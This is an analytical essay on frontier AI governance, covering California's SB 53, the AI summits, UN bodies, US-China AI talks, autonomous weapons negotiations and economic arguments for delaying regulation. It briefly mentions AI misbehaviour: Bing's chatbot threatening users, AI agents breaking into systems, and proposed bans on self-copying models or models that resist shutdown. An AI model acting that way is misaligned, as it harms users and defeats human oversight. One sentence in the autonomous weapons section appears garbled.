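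The group did not recommend most of the cuts, so its advice is unlikely to explain them. More likely, Wiener had learned from the veto how much Newsom would accept and wrote a bill within that limit, a case of anticipated reactions. Without the group, the alternative to SB 53 was probably another veto or no bill, since SB 1047 had already failed. The referral gave both men a respectable basis for a compromise and let Newsom sign SB 53 without appearing to reverse himself.

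Whether SB 53 leads to stronger rules depends partly on what the state learns from it. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The law defines an incident so narrowly that the first summary may contain little, even after the break-ins of 2026.

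## International bodies: summits, panels and dialogues in place of agreed limits

A company can train a model in California and sell access to it almost anywhere, so some researchers and officials want governments to agree on shared limits. These limits might forbid putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, or releasing a model that can copy itself without permission. Since 2023, governments have discussed AI risks at four summits, in new United Nations bodies and in talks between the United States and China. By early December 2026, none of these had a mandate to negotiate a binding limit on frontier AI.

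The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI, but it doesn't define which abilities are too dangerous for a model to have.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration prohibited nothing, and although the signatories agreed to study the risks together, each would write its own policies. The summit also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

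At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made more specific promises. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris, setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. A company that could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or release the model. These promises resembled an international limit, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could enforce them.

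In a separate statement at the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union also said they planned to work on shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement.

Companies made more progress than governments, which reached no agreement on shared thresholds. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies. A few of the 12, such as Nvidia, had not been among the original 16, and xAI had published only a draft. Mistral, the leading developer in the host country, had not published a policy.

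### Paris and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The programme covered safety alongside jobs, culture, public services and investment, and President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

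Britain and the United States gave very different reasons for refusing to sign the statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied. The statement contained no binding limits, so the refusals did not block any.

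Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. The others included skills, scientific research and access to computing power. Most countries have no frontier developer, and many worry at least as much about lacking access to the technology as about an accident in an American laboratory. As more countries joined the summits, the agenda moved towards what they wanted to discuss. This may explain why safety became less prominent better than any effort to suppress the subject.

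More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The wider support came with weaker terms, since the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. Companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Neither promise would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which the Seoul commitments were at least supposed to do.

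### Two bodies at the United Nations

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body of 39 experts in October 2023. In their final report, in September 2024, the experts recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. They also considered an international AI agency with powers of its own. They did not recommend one at that stage, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. They set no date for revisiting the question and did not say how serious the risks would have to be.

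Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month, promising to create both the panel and the dialogue. The UN General Assembly settled their terms in August 2025.

| Body or agreement | Mandate | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body | Recommend how countries should govern AI together | It could only advise. |
| Global Digital Compact | Set shared goals for digital technology, including AI | It is not legally binding. |
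| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year | It may not prescribe policies or cover military uses. |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments, companies and others together once a year | It produces a summary by its co-chairs, not a negotiated text, and excludes military uses. |

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They may report, for example, that models are helping novices to design biological weapons, but they may not recommend that governments ban such models. This restriction guards against the charge that the panel is taking over governments' decisions, but the United States still called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

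Under the 2025 resolution, the panel's first report was to inform the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. A second will follow in New York in 2027. The co-chairs will then consult governments on priorities for a review of the Compact, planned for the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. That review is the first point in this timetable when governments could give either body a stronger mandate.

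China supports governing AI through the UN. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. In November, when a journalist asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, another spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", according to the Chinese news site Jiemian (2026). China has an obvious interest in a forum where developing countries hold most of the votes, but that majority is also a fair argument for the forum's legitimacy.

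### A deadline for red lines

On 22 September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The journalist Maria Ressa, who later joined the UN panel, presented it at the General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to ban everywhere, and on how to enforce the bans. The organisers' examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, systems that copy themselves and systems that people cannot shut down.

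The call did not commit its signatories to a particular list. This probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it left governments with the hardest part, deciding exactly what to prohibit. Even a simple-sounding ban, such as one on AI that nobody can shut down, would require negotiators to decide whether it covers an openly released model with thousands of copies.

The American government responded to the general idea within two days, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The United States has more frontier developers than any other country.

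With less than a month left before the deadline, no forum had opened negotiations on red lines. The Finnish-led declaration of September 2026 came closest, but its supporters favoured compulsory testing before release without binding themselves to require it. Britain's planned Manchester compact would come eleven months after the deadline. Fifteen months was a very short time to agree a treaty, so missing the deadline does not prove that governments were avoiding the question. The lack of any negotiations is better evidence of avoidance, because the signatories had made a specific request and governments had several venues in which to take it up.

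### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A limit that the United States and China both accepted would cover most of the leading developers. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they next held a dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, and that China's commerce ministry called it the first under that mechanism.

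Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the commitments each government published afterwards. The two governments would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

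On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing good practice would not set limits, but governments that test models in similar ways could more easily agree later on which results should stop a release.

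The incident channel would also require each government to first make its major AI companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. The United States still had no general federal law requiring such reports, so its officials could alert China only to incidents that companies chose to report or that officials discovered themselves.

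Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described similar gaps. It proposed that the November talks define "major risk" and decide which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. It also called for notification deadlines and consequences for failing to notify.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, other governments cannot know which decisions the agreement covers.

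Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders at the same gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But the same day he told Fox News that he and Xi favoured moderate regulation for safety reasons, Reuters reported (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026). The two positions are compatible if he would accept rules agreed with China but not rules made by an international body.

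The promised exchange had still not taken place on 24 November, when the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin that it should cover what developers must do before releasing a system. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it happened. A week or so without an announcement is weak evidence that they cancelled it, particularly as Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

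Running the AI dialogue through trade officials may matter more than a late meeting. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the first dialogue, are also their countries' chief trade negotiators, and the preparations were part of the trade talks. This puts AI on the agenda of senior officials who meet often, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

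### How a few states can hold back the rest

Many international bodies decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, works this way. Its members have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

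Before its review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules for autonomous weapons, but not on whether the rules should be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The Greek technology magazine InfoCom (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while major arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

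Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers. Diplomats told reporters that its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. The consensus rule allowed one country to block the talks in a traceable way, which scholars could not find in Gary.

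On 21 November, the conference's 128 member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" but noted that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. In a General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Resolutions there need only a majority but are not binding.

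Supporters of a treaty can leave a forum that requires consensus and negotiate one among themselves, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar agreement on frontier AI could leave out the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. It might still have some effect if its members barred companies from selling untested models in their markets, much as the European Union's AI Act binds American developers that do business there.

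Consensus also has a purpose, because a state that has accepted a rule is more likely to follow it than one that lost a vote. This matters most when the rule is aimed at a few powerful states, but requiring consensus also lets those states delay agreement for as long as they choose.

### The case for building knowledge first

The best argument for panels and dialogues comes from the history of nuclear testing. Governments could not ban underground tests with confidence until they could tell a small explosion from an earthquake. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to work on this, and the group spent two decades designing and trying out an international network for sharing seismic data. When governments negotiated a complete test ban between 1994 and 1996, they based its monitoring system largely on this work.

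A treaty on frontier AI would face a similar problem. Inspectors would need a way to check what a company had trained and what the model could do, without taking the company's secrets. Inspectors would also need shared definitions, and governments that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree on how to measure it. Supporters of the UN panel can reasonably argue that an assessment by experts from many countries will persuade governments that distrust American or British research.

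But the test-ban experts had the narrower job of designing ways to check a particular prohibition that governments were already considering. The UN panel summarises research on AI in general and is not allowed to propose a prohibition. The closer parallel is the network of government AI institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit and runs joint tests of models. It has no treaty to prepare for either, and in December 2025 its members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

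Shared knowledge did not remove the political obstacles to the test ban. India blocked consensus on the finished text in 1996, so its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has never entered into force because all 44 listed countries must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

The summits can be credited with a more modest success in regulation. California's SB 53 and the European code of practice both call for written risk frameworks like those the companies first jointly promised in Seoul. But no international body has taken up the companies' other promise in Seoul to hold back any model that exceeds its developer's own thresholds.

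## When waiting is the better choice

A government that postpones a rule on frontier AI can write a better one later, when it knows more. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value this opportunity, and their results justify some delays. But those results depend on decision-makers acting on what they learn, which legislatures often fail to do.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed choices such as whether to develop a tract of wild land. Nobody knows how much people will value the land in its natural state in twenty years, and a planner who develops it cannot restore it. If she waits, she can still develop it later, using whatever she learns in the meantime.

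Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the result in a simple form. Let D and P stand for the future benefits of developing and preserving the land, both of them uncertain. A planner who decides today picks whichever is higher on average, while one who waits picks whichever turns out to be higher. The difference is the option value of waiting:

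E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

E means the average over all possible futures. The option value is never negative, because a planner who knows more can always make the choice she would have made without the new information. It is zero if the same choice is better in every possible future, since the information would then not change her decision. The planner still has to weigh this value against the benefits she gives up by not building now.

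Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Waiting has option value only if the planner learns something by waiting and can still choose freely afterwards. The OECD similarly lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather information as the conditions for option value. A legislature that postpones an AI bill is unlikely to gain this benefit if nobody is doing the research or collecting the reports that would inform its later decision.

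In both 1974 papers, waiting meant leaving the land or the forest alone. Opponents of early AI rules use the same reasoning to argue for leaving companies alone, because they regard the rule as the step that is hard to reverse. But adopting a rule and leaving companies alone can both have effects that are hard to reverse. A company can't recover what it has spent on compliance, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights widely.

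*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) includes both kinds of irreversibility in one model. In its example, a policy costs $2 billion and permanently ends the emission of a pollutant. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor adopting the policy now. But each ton of the pollutant is equally likely to cost society $10 or $30 a year, and the government will find out which in ten years. Waiting, and adopting the policy only if the cost is $30, is better by $87 million. If the pollutant breaks down half as fast, so that the damage lasts longer, acting at once is better by $162 million.

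Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. If the cost per ton is either zero or $40, the average is unchanged but the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million, because the government might avoid paying for a policy that does no good. The advantage rises even though the worst case is worse, because Pindyck assumes the government will certainly adopt the policy if the cost turns out to be high. In his original example, a chance of about 15% that it would fail to do so is enough to cancel the $87 million advantage.

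### An invented example

The following invented example shows the same point in a simpler case. Its numbers do not estimate any real risk.

A legislature is considering a safety rule for frontier models. The rule costs 10 units (C) and, if adopted now, prevents the harm completely. There is a 10% chance (p) that the risk is serious, in which case the harm would cause a loss of 1,000 units (L). Waiting a few years would reveal whether the risk is serious. If it is, there is a 2% chance (h) that the harm occurs during the wait. After the wait, the legislature adopts the rule with probability q. If it does not, the expected later harm is a tenth of L (g = 0.1).

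Acting now costs C, or 10. The expected cost of waiting is:

p[hL + qC + (1 − q)gL]

The terms in brackets are the harm during the wait, the cost of adopting the rule later, and the harm if the legislature still does nothing. All three arise only if the risk is serious, because otherwise there is no harm and no need for the rule.

If the legislature is certain to act on bad news (q = 1), the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (20 + 10) = 3, much less than from acting now. If it would act only one time in five (q = 0.2), the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (20 + 2 + 80) = 10.2, slightly more than from acting now. The two choices have the same expected loss when q is about 0.22. The table also shows the effect of changing one of the other numbers.

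| Assumptions | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature is certain to act later (q = 1) | 10 | 3 | Wait |
| It acts one time in five (q = 0.2) | 10 | 10.2 | Act now |
| It is certain to act, but the chance of harm during the wait is 10% | 10 | 11 | Act now |
| It acts one time in five, but the chance that the risk is serious is 5% | 10 | 5.1 | Wait |

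Whether a legislature should wait depends partly on how reliably it will act later, except in two cases. It should not wait if the harm is likely to occur before it acts, and it should wait if the harm is so unlikely that a rule's burdens would outweigh its benefits. In other cases, two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about delay because only one of them trusts the legislature to act later.

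Estimating q requires political judgment. California's governor could sign a new bill soon after his expert group reported, but a frontier AI bill in the US Congress can fail even when most senators support it. A majority, a finished draft and a fixed decision date are better reasons to expect action than a minister's assurance.

The example leaves out several complications. Real research rarely settles whether a risk is serious, so a legislature may wait and still not know. A rule may prevent only some of the harm, or cause harm of its own by driving researchers elsewhere. The example also omits partial measures and the fact that the companies that bear C are usually not the people who would suffer L. Finally, it treats q as fixed, but an accident during the wait could raise q sharply, as Birkland's work on disasters suggests, and an industry that grows richer in that time could lower it.

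### Why control gets harder with time

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting makes regulation better informed but harder to carry out. A government can easily change a new technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In the invented example, each year of delay would raise C and lower q.

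Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are cheap to correct. A society that builds many small power plants can abandon a bad design more easily than one that builds a few huge plants, although it gives up some economies of scale. When nobody knew what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, which lose less money if the decision turns out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain who should count as affected by a technology, or how people with little power could influence decisions about it.

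In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson tested the dilemma against some forty years of experience and concluded that it is real but often less disabling than it sounds. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up, and air quality still improved. They understood the pollutants even when the engines were new. Parson warns that catching up this way works only if nature does not suffer sudden or irreversible damage.

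His second group of successes consists of complex systems that can fail catastrophically, such as nuclear plants and airliners. Regulators could not calculate the risks reliably, but there were few operators, and nearly everyone accepted the need for strict precautions. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but people don't yet agree on precautions to the same extent, and some developers release models that anyone can modify.

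In the third group, scientists themselves raised the possibility of a catastrophe. In the 1970s, researchers paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) while experts assessed the dangers, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. The government could wait for evidence at little risk because the researchers were waiting too. In the invented example, a complete pause would reduce h to zero, so waiting would never be worse than acting now. But the pause would also delay any benefits of the technology.

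Parson lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies that are hardest to manage, because one name covers many activities with different risks. For these technologies, he recommends controls that regulators adopt early and can later tighten or loosen. He acknowledges that this would shift authority from elected bodies to technical experts.

### The dispute over evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the AI version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that early measures could do harm. It also says that waiting may not resolve the problem quickly, because the technology changes fast, studies of its risks take time, and AI companies own much of the relevant information.

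The dilemma is most severe for loss of control. If that risk is substantial, preventing it would take years of technical research and of building the government's ability to test models, so the work would have to begin before anyone could prove it was needed. The 2025 edition also tells policymakers to consider the drawbacks of preparing for something that may never happen. It places particular value on evidence from independent evaluators, since companies have financial reasons to judge their own systems favourably.

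In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks if they want "highly committal" measures. They proposed a catalogue of the ways AI might cause harm, research on its marginal risk (how much it adds to the danger from existing technology), a catalogue of possible policies, and a plan for which policies to adopt under which conditions. In 2025 a larger group, including all three leaders of California's expert group, published a related article in *Science*.

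Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that nobody could tell when such goals had been met. For example, a public database of AI risks already existed and arguably met the first goal. They also think the available evidence is skewed. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and companies generally have little reason to publicise such failures. Some harms are hard to measure, and others come without warning. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

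Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' past arguments for delay. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess which concerns AI. The passages sound alike, but this is weak evidence, because a false excuse in one debate can be a sound reason in another. They make a stronger point in reporting that the 2024 article did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors, one of them a vice president at Meta. The article later gained a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The undisclosed affiliations are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

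Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how the developer goes about it, like a required nutrition label. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of information can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce that information.

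They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had only one of the 15 in place, a government AI institute. The European Union had nine fully in place and five partly in place.

Suppose a reporting duty in the invented example prevented no harm directly but gave legislators evidence that raised q from 0.2 to 0.5. The expected cost of waiting would fall from 10.2 to 7.5. If the reporting duty cost less than 2.5, adopting it and postponing the safety rule would have a lower expected cost than either adopting the safety rule now or waiting without the reporting duty.

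Casper and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that their measures would burden developers, and they reply that the leading companies have already promised to do many of these things. The second is that documents produced under process rules will lead to stricter rules and lawsuits. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. That answer is somewhat incomplete, since a frightening document can also lead to a bad rule. But lawyers already advise companies not to put dangers in writing, so some of the evidence would never exist without a duty to keep records.

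The two groups are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, though they did not specify what regulators should do about them. The groups disagree mainly about whether the law should compel companies to provide information before the evidence of danger is strong. Whether someone wants to wait will depend on whether they see a reporting duty as "highly committal" or as paperwork for a few rich companies.

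### Thresholds that turn out to be wrong

Another argument for waiting is that an early rule may regulate the wrong thing and be hard to change. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new AI rules only after researchers understand the marginal risk. The researchers Sara Hooker, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler point out that computing power can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. California's governor raised a similar objection in his 2024 veto.

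Casper and colleagues agree that a threshold based on computing power or cost is a crude basis for banning a release. They defend it for process rules, where a mistake means that a company fills in forms unnecessarily. They add that it may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well themselves. Their defence addresses companies that the threshold catches by mistake, but not dangerous models that fall below it.

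Thresholds can also be wrong in industry's favour. Genus and Stirling mention that in the 1930s the findings of the leading scientific authority on lead resulted in a wrong limit for safe exposure. They blame the influence that a few experts can have over a field. Waiting for scientific agreement would not have helped if one man's work dominated the science.

How long a mistake lasts depends on how easily officials can correct it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. But it also called for regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The review procedure helped, but so did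 the discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica and the arrival of substitutes.

A duty to review a rule does not always lead to timely changes. Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency set a standard for lead in 1978 and did not tighten it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90%.

### Ways to postpone without giving up

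Governments and companies can also decide in advance what will end the wait. An if-then commitment specifies a finding and the action that will follow it. For instance, a developer might promise that if tests show a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, it will hold back the model until certain safeguards are ready. The companies' promises at the Seoul summit took roughly this form.

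Several developers added safeguards in 2025 after tests for this kind of help were inconclusive, which is some evidence that such commitments affect behaviour. But the companies wrote the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results themselves. A law could use the same form and give those jobs to somebody else.

An automatic trigger sets what happens if officials fail to decide. The best test of this approach may be the American hazardous waste law of 1984, which set bans that would take effect automatically if the Environmental Protection Agency didn't issue rules in time. The agency issued rules for the last wastes on the original schedule by the final deadline in May 1990. The law also gave it six months to regulate any waste it identified later, but with no automatic ban, and the agency missed such deadlines until an environmental group sued.

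The contrast suggests the threatened bans worked, although six months was also a shorter deadline. Haste may also cause problems. In 1992 a federal court rejected parts of the last scheduled rule.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This can make it easier to pass a rule whose effects are uncertain, and supporters must defend the rule again later. Congress attached sunsets to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. By the time another sunset approached in 2015, Edward Snowden had revealed that the government was using one of the remaining temporary powers to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The deadline helped critics win a law that ended the practice. Congress had to make a decision both times, but it passed a significant restriction only after new information had come out.

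A sunset clause is risky for an AI safety rule because opponents could end the rule by blocking its renewal, even if they lacked the votes to repeal it. A review clause avoids this by keeping the rule in force while officials reconsider it, but it puts less pressure on them to finish the review.

A duty to respond is the mildest of these designs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents and cannot order anyone to follow its advice, but the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days, and the board publicly classifies replies as acceptable or unacceptable. By the board's own count, recipients have acted favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations, though that includes easy changes as well as hard ones. The board's reputation and the public's fear of crashes probably matter as much as the deadline.

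These designs all work better on an agency than on a legislature. Courts can order an agency to meet a deadline in a statute, but a legislature can vote to move a date it set for its own rules, as the European Union did with its rules for high-risk AI.
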